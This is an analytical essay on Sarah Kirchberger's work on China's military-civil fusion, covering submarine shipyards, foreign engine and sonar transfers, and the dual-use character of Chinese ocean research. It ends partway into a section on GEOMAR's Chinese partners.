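# Sarah Kirchberger on China's Military-Civil Fusion and Dual-Use Technology

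## What military-civil fusion is and how Kirchberger studies it

Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese state policy of using civilian technology, firms and research to speed up military modernization, and vice versa. Sarah Kirchberger, a German sinologist and naval analyst, has spent more than a decade studying China's submarines and its equipment for detecting foreign ones, a part of the arms industry where the policy matters a good deal. She is academic director of the Institute for Security Policy at Kiel University, vice president of the German Maritime Institute and a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.

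Kirchberger trained as a specialist in Chinese domestic politics and took her doctorate in sinology in 2004, according to Policy Forum's *Sarah Kirchberger*. From 2007 to 2010 she was a naval analyst in the surface vessel division of the Hamburg shipbuilder Blohm+Voss, according to The Alphen Group's *Sarah Kirchberger*. In the interview *China*, she told Jan Wiedemann (2018) that she had until then studied how the Communist Party works, but that in the warship export trade she met "a very different side of China", a rising technological power whose rearmament worried its neighbours. She then spent six years as a junior professor in Hamburg and wrote a book on the Chinese navy that drew on both her sinology and her work in shipbuilding. She moved to Kiel in 2017. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which later heard her testimony, lists Mandarin among her languages in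 *Dr. Sarah Kirchberger*. This matters because much of her evidence comes from Chinese technical journals.

Her main texts, by date:

- 2015: *Assessing China's Naval Power*, the book that came out of the Hamburg years.
- 2019: "China's Defence Industry", a chapter with Johannes Mohr on how the arms sector works and where its money comes from.
- 2021: *The China Plan*, a transatlantic strategy paper for the Atlantic Council, of which she is a co-author.
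- 2022: *Russia-China Relations*, a volume she edited with Svenja Sinjen and Nils Wörmer.
- April 2023: *China’s Undersea Warfare* (2023), her testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress.
- September 2023: *China's Submarine Industrial Base* (2023), No. 31 in the China Maritime Report series of the US Naval War College.
- 2024: *Chinas Fähigkeiten im Bereich der Unterwasser-Seekriegsführung* (2024), an article on Chinese undersea warfare in the German journal SIRIUS.
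- January 2025: *Neither Fish Nor Fowl* (2025), with the retired US Navy captain Christopher Carlson, on a new type of Chinese submarine.

Kirchberger's most important texts on fusion date from 2023 and 2024. They overlap heavily. The German article, as she notes, reworks the testimony and the report, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation. Her later work covers related subjects. Her article with Carlson opens with satellite sightings of an unknown boat at a Wuhan shipyard, and at a panel covered in DVIDS's *Program on Applied Security Studies Panel* (2025) she spoke about Chinese coercion at sea, from water cannon to cable cutting.

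### From integration to fusion

Chinese leaders wanted civilian and military industry to support each other long before Xi Jinping took power. From the late 1970s, Deng Xiaoping's government pushed arms factories that had too few orders to make civilian goods, under the slogan *junmin jiehe*, "combining the military and the civilian". English-language writers usually call this civil-military integration. At first it mostly meant arms plants producing for consumer markets. As commercial firms overtook the state arms makers in fields such as electronics, planners became more interested in using commercial technology for the military.

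*Ronghe* (fusion) is a stronger word than *jiehe* (integration) and reflects a wider ambition. Integration left the military and civilian systems separate, with exchanges between them. A military plant might sell motorcycles, or an approved civilian supplier might deliver parts. Fusion aims at a common base, in which planners design laboratories, infrastructure, technical standards and training for both uses from the start. Hu Jintao used the phrase "military-civil fusion" in his report to the 2007 party congress. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the party leadership created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, chaired by Xi. Kirchberger cites the defence analyst Richard Bitzinger's 2021 article, "China's Shift from Civil-Military Integration to Military-Civil Fusion", for the concept.

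By then, "military-civil fusion" had become an accusation as well as the name of a policy. The U.S. State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, from 2020, describes a strategy to make the PLA, China's armed forces, "world class" by 2049 by removing the barriers between civilian research and commerce and the defence sector. The department says the strategy includes acquiring foreign technology through investment, talent recruitment, joint research and theft. Its officials wrote the document to warn firms and universities, and the supporting links lead to American speeches and fact sheets, so it is better evidence of how the US government understood the policy than of how Chinese ministries carry it out. Its list of target technologies includes quantum computing and AI but no maritime technologies.

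Chinese officials have used the phrase less often in public since then. The 2022 party congress report refers to "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", which means much the same thing. European analysts still treat fusion as current policy, but some describe it in much stronger terms than others. Altynay Junusova and Antonia Hmaidi, in *Europe’s research dilemma*, a 2026 commentary for the Berlin China institute MERICS, make the fairly modest claim that Beijing increasingly allocates research money by strategic priorities, including military ones. *China’s PLA and Europe’s Supply Chain Trap* (2026), from the Stockholm institute ISDP, goes further and describes a mandate to systematically transfer commercial technology, research capability and industrial capacity to the armed forces. Till Eckert (2026) makes the strongest claim of the three in *Professor der Bundeswehr-Uni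 forscht mit militärnahen Einrichtungen in China*, an investigation that the German newsroom Correctiv published on 4 December. He describes fusion as a state doctrine under which all civilian research knowledge must be open to the military on request.

Eckert cites unnamed staff of Western intelligence services, who say that the party's Central Military Commission organizes the transfer. Xi chairs that body too, so the claim is compatible with the American description of 2020, but it leaves open how much the separate fusion commission still does.

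### Kirchberger's definition

In the submarine report, Kirchberger defines military-civil fusion as a core Chinese strategy of military-technological innovation. It "aims to leverage civilian technological innovation" for faster military modernization, and to turn China into a technological superpower. Her definition covers what the Chinese state wants, but not how well the plan works or whether Chinese scientists have any choice in the matter.

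Characteristically, Kirchberger introduces military-civil fusion while describing a shipyard. Bohai Shipyard in Huludao, which builds all of China's nuclear submarines, described itself on its website in 2017 as an "official research base" for "localizing" important technical equipment. She reads this as an allusion to the yard's role in military-civil fusion. The wording is documented on an archived page, but the link to the policy is her inference. It is a reasonable one for a yard that builds merchant ships and submarines on one site, though the phrase would also fit a plain programme of replacing imports. She is similarly careful about the shipyards in general, calling the removal of military bottlenecks through fusion a "likely" aim.

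Kirchberger uses the term in a second, stronger sense in the German article. She writes that China has no separation between civilian and military ocean research, and puts "military-civil fusion" in brackets as the name for that condition. The term here describes something that already exists, rather than something Beijing is trying to bring about. If fusion were still only an aim, one would have to ask how far each institute had got. Kirchberger instead concludes that every Chinese oceanographic project is a possible military project by default, though she draws this conclusion only for ocean research.

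The policy itself is not her main subject in either case. The main text of Kirchberger's testimony mentions it by name twice, once as a probable motive for the way China runs its shipyards and once in the title of a 2018 forum on the AI industry. She mostly describes specific engines, sonars, owners and co-authors, and where each piece of know-how came from. For this she borrows the term IDAR ("introduction, digestion, absorption, re-innovation") from Kevin Pollpeter and Mark Stokes, two American specialists on the Chinese military. It means importing a technology, mastering it and developing it further. She finds this approach common in submarine work. But IDAR can rely on a purely military purchase, such as the Russian submarines China bought in the 1990s and 2000s. It then has little to do with fusion, so a foreign part in a Chinese submarine is not necessarily evidence for the policy.

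### What makes something dual-use

Goods, data, knowledge and research are dual-use if they have both civilian and military applications. The U.S. State Department wrote of the "inherent" dual-use nature of many technologies, which suggests that dual use is a property of the technology itself. Kirchberger made a slightly different claim about oceanography, telling the commission that all research that yields data on a sea area "has the potential to become" dual-use. On this view, whether it does depends largely on who holds the data and what they want them for.

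Her best illustration is the SeaBat T50-P, an echosounder that the Western manufacturer Teledyne makes for mapping the seafloor. In a 2022 study connected with institutes of China's Ministry of Natural Resources, researchers used one alongside a Norwegian instrument to evaluate mapping software. The same model was a key component of the M80B, an unmanned surface boat that surveyed five square kilometres of Antarctic water from a Chinese polar research ship. The M80B's developers were a private company, a survey centre of the State Oceanic Administration and the PLA's Naval Surveying and Mapping Research Institute. Civilian scientists also carry out surveys like the boat's Antarctic one, and an inspector with only the echosounder's data sheet could not have distinguished its use on the boat from its use in the ministry-linked study.

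This is why a list of forbidden goods will miss a lot. It also means that a possible military use, or a military partner somewhere in the chain, does not show that a particular delivery improved any submarine. Kirchberger says such exchanges "may have inadvertently contributed" to Chinese capabilities.

### Why submarines

Undersea warfare suits this kind of study because China started far behind, which gives an analyst a better chance of seeing where each improvement came from. Kirchberger counts three periods of outside help. From 1950 to about 1960, the Soviet Union supplied technology that was already old. From about 1980 to 1989, Western countries sold China sonars, helicopters and engines. Russia became a supplier again after the Soviet collapse. Between these periods, Chinese designers were largely on their own. The country's first ballistic missile submarine reportedly never made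 a deterrent patrol. In 2023 Kirchberger compared eight or nine Chinese nuclear attack submarines of the current type with about fifty American ones. She also quotes Tu Liangcheng, a professor in Wuhan, who said in 2016 that China was thirty years behind the United States in detecting submarines.

The civilian route also mattered more here than it might have elsewhere. Western governments stopped selling arms to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, but the embargo left some dual-use fields open. China continued to receive marine diesel engines and instruments for mapping the sea floor.

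Knowledge of the ocean is also dual-use. A submarine crew needs exact maps of the seabed. It also needs to know how salt and temperature are layered in the water, because the layers bend sound and so determine who can hear whom, and what background noise to expect, from whales to earthquakes. Oceanographers and climate scientists gather much of this information for their own research. As early as 2018, Kirchberger told Wiedemann that Chinese surveys in the Indian Ocean, ostensibly pure science, were just as useful for preparing submarine operations.

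The stakes have grown since her testimony. In February 2026 the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, told the same commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. In March Andrew Erickson (2026) also described heavy Chinese investment. Undersea warfare is a good case to study, but the same features that make it useful also make it unusual. Few other weapons depend so much on environmental science, so findings about submarines do not necessarily apply to missiles or computer chips.

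### Working from open sources

The last peculiarity of the field is secrecy. Every navy classifies the details of its submarines, and China publishes neither itemized budgets nor build schedules. Outsiders have sometimes learned of a new type only when a finished boat appeared in a satellite image or someone's video. Chinese leaders also like to advertise breakthroughs, and Kirchberger warns that they routinely use disinformation about advanced weapons.

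Kirchberger collects and compares many kinds of open material. She reads Chinese technical journals, company and institute websites, news reports in several languages, and brochures from arms fairs. She also uses other analysts' work on satellite images and interviews engineers and naval officers on condition of anonymity. Job advertisements for engineering graduates can reveal what an institute works on, what facilities it has and how many people it employs. The authors' affiliations in journals are often as useful as the articles, and she uses them to connect PLA Unit 92578 in Beijing with research on fuel cells and lithium-ion batteries for submarines. A researcher's affiliation can vary between articles. One researcher is listed in 2015 under a naval equipment institute in Shanghai and in other articles under a numbered PLA unit.

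Kirchberger also checks Chinese advertising against the reactions of foreign customers. When Thailand objected that the Chinese diesel engine for the submarine it had ordered was unproven, she inferred that no Chinese submarine had yet used the engine.

One of Kirchberger's footnotes shows how far wrong such inferences can go and how they get corrected. In 2016 Bohai Shipyard hastily put up a large covered hall, and observers guessed that it was for submarines. Carlson, later her co-author, argued in 2017 that it might well be for commercial work, partly because the foundation looked too weak to carry a nuclear submarine. In January 2023 a submarine came out of the hall, and by April Carlson had withdrawn every objection. The yard had removed a wall that blocked the way to the dock and acquired a launch barge whose rails lined up with those of the hall, and the builders had used concrete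 at least twice as strong as he had assumed. Kirchberger prints the correction in full. Satellite pictures had clearly shown the hall but were poor evidence of its purpose, which took more than six years to settle.

Chinese announcements also take patience to assess. In 2018 a designer disclosed "Project 912", a programme for very large underwater drones. A year later Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, judged that the disclosure was more about signalling than imminent development. In early 2023 a picture of a heavily armed drone of that class appeared at an arms fair. Kirchberger reports all this and adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the pictured drone belongs to Project 912.

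Kirchberger says at the start of her testimony that she had no access to the classified evidence Western navies hold from encounters with Chinese submarines and from technical measurements, or to China's internal evaluations of its own systems. She writes that the resulting gap is "likely considerable and cannot be bridged in a public testimony". She repeats the warning in the German article and asks readers to keep it in mind, but says open sources still allow approximate findings.

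The gap weakens some of her claims more than others. A sceptical reader can check ownership, co-authorship and equipment deliveries in public sources, at least where the web pages survive, but will find very little public evidence of performance. For example, the coming Type 096 missile submarine's chances of survival depend on how much noise it makes, and her figure of less than 105 decibels is what a Chinese military commentator expects.

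## How civilian industry and foreign firms contribute to Chinese naval technology

Most of the routes Kirchberger describes are legal. Foreign companies order merchant ships from Chinese yards, sell businesses to Chinese buyers, license engines and deliver instruments. She calls such practices "ingenious methods beyond traditional espionage" and refers readers to a 2021 book edited by William Hannas and Didi Tatlow for the full range of legal and illegal methods. In 2021, however, an Estonian court sentenced the marine scientist Tarmo Kouts, who had held a post at NATO's undersea research centre in Italy, to three years in prison for working for Chinese intelligence. Kirchberger thinks too little about the case is public to say what China gained from it.

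### Merchant ships and submarines in the same yards

The three Chinese shipyards that build submarines, Bohai in Huludao, Wuchang in Wuhan and Jiangnan in Shanghai, also work for commercial customers. Jiangnan's naval yard lies inside its commercial yard and takes up about 1.4 of the site's 11.5 square kilometres. Kirchberger calls combining naval and commercial work in this way unusual, because warships need different skills, materials and suppliers from merchant ships, and submarines differ even more.

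Foreign customers bring the yards money and know-how. According to figures Kirchberger cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, four Chinese yards that build both naval and commercial ships received at least 211 commercial orders between 2019 and 2021. Foreign companies, including some from Taiwan, France and Japan, placed 64 percent of them. Joint ventures with Japanese, South Korean and French shipbuilders also raised the yards' technical standards. The yards now routinely use modern design software and modular construction, in which workers build a ship in large sections and then join them.

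The figure counts orders, not money, and Kirchberger does not name the four yards, so it cannot show how much foreign revenue reached the three that build submarines. CSIS says only that profits "may have" helped to pay for naval development. Kirchberger also notes that China's state shipbuilding sector is surprisingly unprofitable, although it has the world's fullest order books, and suggests that expensive prototypes such as aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines may be to blame. Warships could be using up the profits from merchant ships, or there may never have been much profit to pass on.

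Kirchberger's claim about why Chinese shipyards combine civilian and naval work is weaker than her claim about its effect. She names two aims, military-civil fusion and a general wish to raise shipbuilding standards, but calls both only "likely". For fusion she cites a CSIS overview of the Chinese navy, not a Chinese planning document. Ordinary business reasons would lead to much the same arrangement, since owners of expensive docks have reason to keep them busy between warships. Arms plants had also been taking civilian work since Deng's time, well before fusion. Still, better cranes and design software are useful for building warships whatever the planners intended.

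Building merchant ships can improve a yard's docks, welding and scheduling, but it helps much less with making a reactor quiet. This fits Kirchberger's finding in 2023 that China's big yards had nearly caught up with those of Japan and South Korea, while its submarines still had weaknesses in propulsion and quieting. By then, designers at the 701st Research Institute of CSSC, the state shipbuilding conglomerate, saw warship design as a bigger bottleneck than yard capacity. They reportedly used an AI program to design a warship's entire electrical system in one day, a job that normally took 300 working days.

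### Listed subsidiaries and changing names

Kirchberger considers state credit and the stock market more important sources of money than orders for merchant ships. Since Beijing began restructuring the arms sector in 1998–99, state arms groups have listed subsidiaries on stock exchanges. The groups, their subsidiaries, state banks and private firms have also bought shares in one another, and state banks give the groups generous credit lines. In their 2019 chapter, Kirchberger and Mohr discuss this network as a "military-industrial-financial complex". The listed subsidiaries can raise money from investors in China and abroad, and they can form joint ventures with foreign firms or buy them outright.

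Kirchberger uses China Haiphong, which makes communication and navigation equipment for submarines and underwater drones, to show how hard such companies are to follow. It began in 1993 as Gansu Sanxing Petrochemical, went public in 1996, became China Electronics Guangtong in 2004 and took its present name in 2018. In 2019 it bought three companies outright and stakes in three more, according to the Chinese brokerage study she relies on.

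The petrochemical firm's move into sonar looks like the result of a backdoor listing rather than in-house development. In a backdoor listing, a group moves businesses it already controls into a company already listed on a stock exchange. One of the 2019 purchases, Haisheng Technology, was a subsidiary of the 715th Research Institute, a leading developer of Chinese sonar. Backdoor listings have ordinary financial uses, so the name changes do not prove that anyone was trying to hide anything. The company's full Chinese name even contains the words for "marine defence" and "information countermeasures", although its English name, China Marine Information Electronics Company, sounds far more harmless.

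In December 2020 the US government put the 715th institute on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it. In April 2023 Kirchberger could find neither Haisheng nor China Haiphong on that list. An exporter who checked only the list would have missed the two firms' connection to the institute, which is one reason she wants a public database of such firms.

### ATB Schorch and the MAN turbines

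Buying a foreign company can bring in patents, machines and experienced staff all at once. The Wolong Group, a private company and China's largest maker of electric motors, took over the German manufacturer ATB Schorch in 2011. Schorch's products included special motors for submarines. Wolong advertised generators and drives for "naval and defense vessels" on its website, without saying which types.

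The German side hoped that the new owner would invest in its factories and laboratories. In a 2019 interview that Kirchberger quotes, works council head Olaf Caplan said the owner's real purpose was instead to transfer know-how and move first components and then whole products to China. He also said that the managers in Germany no longer had any say.

Wolong's takeover of the company is a matter of public record. The account of what followed comes only from Caplan, whose job was to defend the German workforce. Neither he nor Kirchberger says that submarine motors went to the Chinese navy. Caplan also complained about the quality of the products now made in China, so Wolong apparently did not gain all of the company's skill by buying it.

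Kirchberger's second German case has a much closer military connection. In 2024 the German government blocked the sale of MAN's gas-turbine business to a subsidiary of CSSC's 703rd Research Institute in Harbin, which develops boilers, turbines and gearboxes for the Chinese navy. China had been building naval gas turbines under a Ukrainian licence, which helps explain the interest in MAN's business. Kirchberger says the institute had contributed to the propulsion of all the navy's large ships and submarines, but her source is a press release from a company that had sold the institute test equipment. She calls the case only "possibly" similar to Schorch. It shows that a naval institute's subsidiary tried to buy a foreign turbine business, but because the sale never went through, it isn't evidence that any technology was transferred.

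### What China did with imported engines and sonars

Pollpeter and Stokes found three approaches in Chinese arms companies: original innovation, "integrated innovation" (combining existing technologies), and IDAR (importing a technology and building on it). Two engines in Kirchberger's material show how much IDAR's results can vary.

China succeeded with the Stirling engine. A diesel engine needs air, so a conventional submarine has to come up to snorkel depth every few days to recharge its batteries. A Stirling engine runs on heat from outside its cylinders and can use oxygen stored on board, so it can charge the batteries underwater. China got the technology from Sweden in the 1980s, apparently legally. According to Chinese commentators cited by Kirchberger, CSSC's 711th Research Institute had a first prototype in 1998 and a finished system in 2005, which extended how long a submarine could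 stay submerged from two or three days to more than two weeks. In 2021 official Chinese media announced a 320-kilowatt version and called it the most powerful in the world. Only Chinese sources make that claim, but Russia, which has far more experience building submarines, had not put any comparable system into service by 2023.

The other engine is a German diesel, the MTU 396. Shaanxi Diesel Engine Heavy Industry has built it under licence for decades, and it seems to power all of China's Song- and Yuan-class submarines. Chinese industry learned to build the engine, but for a long time no submarine went to sea with a Chinese successor.

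Chinese buyers of foreign survey sonars got working instruments and the data those instruments collected, but not a licence to build them. Chinese researchers used a sonar from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg as the main instrument in a survey of the northeastern and central South China Sea, published in 2021. Teledyne supplied the Guangzhou Marine Geological Survey with a ParaSound P70, which maps the layers of sediment beneath the seabed. The 2022 software study used an echosounder that another Norwegian firm, Norbit, had supplied to ocean research institutes in Qingdao. Kirchberger found these cases in company announcements and scientific papers, so they are among her best-documented evidence. However, the buyers were civilian institutes, and she does not show that the navy received these particular data or that Chinese firms copied the instruments.

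### The Thai submarine

An export order made the limits of the licensed diesel public. In 2017 Thailand ordered one S26T, an export version of the Yuan class, for delivery in 2023. The boat was supposed to have MTU engines, but in 2022 the German government refused to license their export. China offered its own diesel, the CHD620, but the Thai navy hesitated because the engine was "unproven".

A German submarine designer whom Kirchberger interviewed guessed that the Thais hesitated because they were worried about the diesel exhaust. When a submarine runs its diesels at snorkel depth, it blows the exhaust out underwater, and every metre of depth adds about 100 millibars of pressure for the exhaust to overcome. If the system doesn't handle this pressure properly, water can enter the engine or fumes can stay in the boat. In 2003 a diesel malfunction suffocated all 70 people aboard a Chinese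 submarine of the older Ming class.

The same designer called marine diesels a "relatively old" technology and "not too complicated to master", and Kirchberger treats the lack of a proven Chinese engine as a surprising weakness of the industry. The navy may have had little reason to pay for a new engine and risk using it while a Chinese factory could build a good German one under licence. The Thai deal shows that decades of access had not produced a substitute that a customer would trust, but it does not show that Chinese engineers were incapable of making one.

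Thailand announced its withdrawal from the contract in October 2023, then reconsidered in May 2024 after a Chinese delegation visited. *中泰簽署S-26T潛艦補充協議! 中延長保固至8年 首艘預計2028年交付* (程, 2026), a roundup of foreign press reports for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reports that the Thai cabinet accepted the Chinese engine in August 2025 and that the two defence ministers signed a supplementary agreement in Beijing on 16 September 2026. Under the agreement, China extends the warranty to eight years and promises spare parts, maintenance and technical support. Delivery is now expected in 2028, five years late.

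This is a weak endorsement of the engine. The project was about 63 percent complete when the German engines failed to arrive, and Thailand might have lost the money it had already paid if it had cancelled. According to 程, some on the Thai side had also wanted $24 million off the price, which China refused.

Pakistan's experience should be more informative, because regular patrols would give the CHD620 engine a service record that other customers could judge. Kirchberger wrote in 2024 that the submarines China was building for Pakistan already had the engine, but that none had been in service in 2023. Under the original timetable, Pakistan should have had four Chinese-built boats by then. China launched the first only in April 2024 (Ansari, 2024, *China launches Pakistan’s Hangor submarine, despite engine row with Germany*). Two years later, Pasricha (2026) described it as a future gain for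 the Pakistani navy in *Pakistan’s first Chinese submarine set to boost naval capability*.

### Submarine production since 2023

Chinese yards have sped up since Kirchberger's testimony. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) estimates that between 2021 and 2025 China launched ten nuclear submarines with a combined displacement of 79,000 tonnes, while the United States launched seven, at 55,000 tonnes (Breaking Defense, *China’s nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US*, February 2026). The IISS analysts attribute the growth to the expansion of the Bohai yard between 2019 and 2022, which included a second construction hall.

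In 2023 Kirchberger proposed a way to judge a new Chinese design without secret measurements. If the navy keeps ordering small batches with minor changes, the design probably still has flaws. A long production run suggests that the navy is satisfied. The Type 093B, a nuclear submarine with vertical launch tubes for missiles, now seems to pass this test, since the IISS analysts count nine boats launched between 2022 and early 2026. But a navy in a hurry might also order a long run of a boat that was only good enough, and Xi has set 2027 as a deadline for military capabilities that could be used against Taiwan.

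The quality of the boats is harder to assess. The IISS analysts still regard Chinese nuclear submarines as relatively noisy, but Breaking Defense points out that this view rests on a US naval intelligence report from 2009. Erickson (2026), however, writes in *Statement for the Record* that China has eased its old weaknesses in propulsion and quieting. He gives much of the credit to Russian technology, some of it supplied willingly and some stolen by China, and mentions reactors, towed sonars and the mounts that keep machinery noise away from the hull. If he is right, foreign merchant orders and civilian joint ventures help to explain how fast China can build submarines, but do much less to explain why the newest ones are quieter.

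Erickson also thinks China may stop building conventional submarines for its own navy and concentrate on nuclear ones, which would make the German diesel less important. One sign of such a shift is the Type 041, a small submarine with a micro-reactor, built at the Wuchang yard rather than Bohai. The first one sank at the pier, but if China has fixed whatever went wrong, Erickson expects it could build many more quickly because the boats are small and fairly cheap.

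## Why she treats Chinese ocean research as potentially military

Many Western governments pay for their oceanographers to work with Chinese colleagues, often because of climate change, and Kirchberger thinks these projects can help the Chinese navy. Her argument in the German article runs roughly like this:

1. Submarine crews, and the forces that hunt them, need seabed maps and data on salinity, temperature and background noise.
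2. Civilian ocean and climate researchers produce such data.
3. Chinese military authors say openly that the armed forces should have it.
4. China does not separate civilian from military ocean research.
5. Outsiders should therefore regard Chinese ocean projects, in principle, as potentially dual-use.

She has in mind projects that map the seabed, lay sensors for salinity, temperature or noise, or seek access to other countries' research databases.

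### How warm water hides a submarine

The military need for ocean data comes from physics. Sound travels faster in warmer and saltier water, and faster under pressure. A common approximation for its speed c, in metres per second, in water of average salinity is:

c = 1449.2 + 4.6T − 0.055T² + 0.00029T³ + 0.016z

Here T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and z is the depth in metres. Suppose wind has mixed the top 50 metres of a sea to a uniform 25 degrees, and the water below cools steadily to 15 degrees at 150 metres. The formula gives about 1,534 metres per second at the surface and 1,535 at 50 metres, where the pressure is a little higher. At 150 metres it gives only 1,509.

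Sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. By Snell's law, the cosine of its angle to the horizontal, divided by its speed, stays constant along its path. Sound that passes almost horizontally from the warm layer into the cooler water is heading down at about 11 degrees when it reaches a depth of 150 metres.

When a ship's sonar is near the surface, sound that leaves it almost level bends gently back up, bounces off the surface and stays in the warm layer. Sound that leaves a little more steeply gets through to the cooler water and curves away downwards. With these figures, the gap between the two starts about three kilometres from the ship just under the warm layer, and about four kilometres away at a depth of 150 metres. Very little of the sonar's sound reaches a submarine in the gap directly, and very little of the submarine's own noise reaches the ship. Some sound still gets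 in by scattering or bouncing off the seabed, so the submarine isn't completely hidden.

If the warm layer were only 20 metres deep, the gap would start after about two kilometres instead of three. A submarine captain who knows the layering can choose a depth to hide at, and a crew hunting the submarine can use the same knowledge to lower a sonar beneath the warm layer. Salinity usually matters less than temperature. One extra gram of salt per kilogram of water adds a little over one metre per second to the speed of sound, while one extra degree adds nearly three. But salinity can make a real difference near river mouths and melting ice.

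Oceanographers measure temperature and salinity at each depth to work out how much heat the sea is storing, and navies need the same profiles. This part of Kirchberger's argument is well founded, although some data loses its military value much sooner than other data. A temperature profile goes out of date with the weather and the season, while a good seabed map stays useful for decades.

### Does civilian data reach the navy?

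Kirchberger relies on a 2020 article by Fan and colleagues, who are PLA researchers, for evidence of what the Chinese military wants. The article, published in the *Journal of Naval University of Engineering*, is about the military use of ocean remote sensing. According to her, they stress that basic ocean research is fundamental to undersea warfare, and they say the armed forces need to be given all relevant data from civilian marine research.

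That is good evidence of what some naval researchers want, but much weaker evidence of what civilian institutes hand over. It also counts slightly against the claim that China has no separation between civilian and military research, because naval researchers would have less reason to call for civilian data if the navy already had all of it.

Kirchberger describes a "military-academic complex" that looks like civilian research from outside but also has the internal task of siphoning off knowledge, data and technology for undersea warfare. She cites no source for this. The best support in her article is the M80B survey boat, a project on which naval and civilian institutes worked together, but it is one project in a very large field.

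The evidence on universities is broader and suggests that their military involvement varies in degree. In *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Joske (2019) counted at least 68 universities that are officially part of the defence system or supervised by China's defence-industry agency. He writes that fusion is breaking down barriers in many universities, but that the barriers have not vanished and universities are not equally involved. Chinese universities also need a security credential to take part in classified weapons projects, and more than 150 had one by November 2017. China would have little need for such credentials if it made no distinction between civilian and military research.

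However, the credentials only limit what a university can learn from the military, and don't stop the military from asking for the university's data. A civilian oceanographer in Qingdao could be ineligible for every secret naval project and still have to hand over temperature profiles on request. So Kirchberger may be wrong about the separation between civilian and military research in general but right that civilian data can reach the military, which is what matters for her argument. Settling the question would require knowing how often the navy requests such data and what it receives.

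Kirchberger does not need this claim to reach her conclusion. In her testimony a year earlier, she reached almost the same conclusion based only on the overlap between civilian and military uses, which she said Chinese researchers openly acknowledge. But that overlap exists in every country with a navy, so by itself it would make German or American oceanography potentially dual-use too. The reason for treating China differently would then be political. China threatens to take Taiwan by force, and submarines could decide the resulting war. Kirchberger states that political judgement at the end of the German article, where she writes that it is not in Europeans' interest to strengthen Chinese undersea warfare through carelessness.

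### What "potentially" leaves open

Kirchberger sets no threshold for calling a project potentially dual-use. Almost any accurate set of ocean data could help some country's submarines, so a research institute cannot use the label to decide which projects to refuse.

The Bohai, the Yellow Sea and, to a lesser extent, the East China Sea are shallow, and Kirchberger considers them about as unsuitable for large missile submarines as the Baltic. Deeper water is available to China's missile submarines in the South China Sea, where Beijing wants to secure a protected area south of its base on Hainan. To reach the open Pacific, they have to pass through closely watched straits in the island chain that includes Japan and Taiwan. Given this geography, a new, detailed survey of those straits or of the waters off Hainan would be far more useful to the Chinese navy than an equally detailed survey off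 Peru.

China's Arctic research may also have military uses. Chinese engineers have published on how submarines can surface through ice. Since at least 2019, Chinese and Russian specialists have met regularly at "polar acoustics" symposiums to discuss underwater communication and fibre-optic hydrophones (underwater microphones) for use beneath the ice. According to Kirchberger, each meeting brings together more than 100 experts from at least 30 research institutions and companies with military ties. Those ties make the military interest fairly clear, even if the work also has scientific value.

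It also matters whether the data is already public. The international Argo programme, for example, has thousands of drifting floats that measure temperature and salinity, and it publishes most of the results within about a day. The Chinese navy can download these results even if a German institute turns down a joint project. Cooperation gives China something extra only where it provides unpublished data, better instruments, new methods or training.

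Kirchberger told the US commission that joint research would probably let China progress much faster than it could alone. Joske argues that research can do harm even if it ends in a published paper, because a foreign partner can also misuse the training and expertise that come with it. Both points are plausible, but neither Kirchberger nor Joske estimates how much joint research speeds up China's progress.

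### Underwater drones and the paper from Bremen

Kirchberger thinks that in underwater-drone research, foreign scientists are especially likely to work with Chinese partners without recognizing the military side. The field has grown quickly in China. She cites the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who reported in 2021 that a Chinese list from 2019 contained 159 underwater-drone projects at more than 40 universities. Four years earlier, only 15 universities had been active. A professor at Hebei University of Science and Technology compiled a separate list, which names 48 universities and 45 companies.

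These figures measure the size of the field, not how much of it is military. A team that builds drones to inspect pipelines counts the same as one that builds drones to follow submarines. A foreign scientist has to look at the partner as well as the topic to tell which kind of team is asking for help.

One of Kirchberger's examples is a 2019 paper on software and control algorithms for underwater robots. One of its authors worked in computer science and electrical engineering at Jacobs University in Bremen, now Constructor University. The Chinese authors came from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) rated both Chinese universities "high risk".

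The rating has four levels: low, medium, high and very high. According to ASPI's *Frequently asked questions*, analysts assign it by how close an institution is to China's military and security apparatus. They use public material, much of it in Chinese, to check whether the defence-industry authorities supervise the institution, whether it has defence laboratories or defence-related research topics, and whether it works with arms companies. They also consider past involvement in espionage or export-control violations. In 2019 Joske placed 20 civilian universities in the "very high" group, 23 in the "high" group and 44 in the two lower ones. About half were therefore still rated medium or low, although ASPI had included universities because of military or security links, or known connections to espionage or human rights abuses.

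Joske listed both of the Bremen author's partner universities as supervised by the defence-industry agency. Huazhong is also the university of Tu Liangcheng, the submarine-detection specialist. These links make the concern reasonable, but the rating applies to a whole university. Shanghai Jiao Tong and Peking University, for instance, jointly run a micro- and nanofabrication laboratory that the PLA established in 1996. That is a good reason to be wary of Shanghai Jiao Tong, but it is weak evidence about the work of its ocean engineers.

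ASPI calls the ratings a decision-support tool, "not a blacklist", and Joske advises universities to consider the technology as well as the partner, and in particular to avoid working with a Chinese institution in any of its defence research areas. This test is more useful than the overall rating. For the Bremen paper, it would mean finding out whether underwater robotics was a defence research area at Huazhong or Shanghai Jiao Tong, which Kirchberger does not discuss.

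Co-authorship also doesn't show that the navy used the software, or what the Bremen scientist contributed to it. A second German example is more worrying because of its subject. A well-known climate modeller published with Chinese underwater-acoustics researchers, also from a "high risk" background, on how sound spreads through water, which sonar operators need to calculate. The modeller also acknowledged Russian state funding. In 2023 Kirchberger wrote that Western scientists in such cases were "likely unaware" of the military implications. In the later German article she says only that they may have been unaware, which is safer because she reports no interviews with them.

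### GEOMAR's Chinese partners

GEOMAR, the large ocean research centre in Kiel, worked for many years with Chinese partners, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Ocean University in Qingdao. Kirchberger notes that the German government explicitly supported this cooperation, so GEOMAR's scientists were following official policy.

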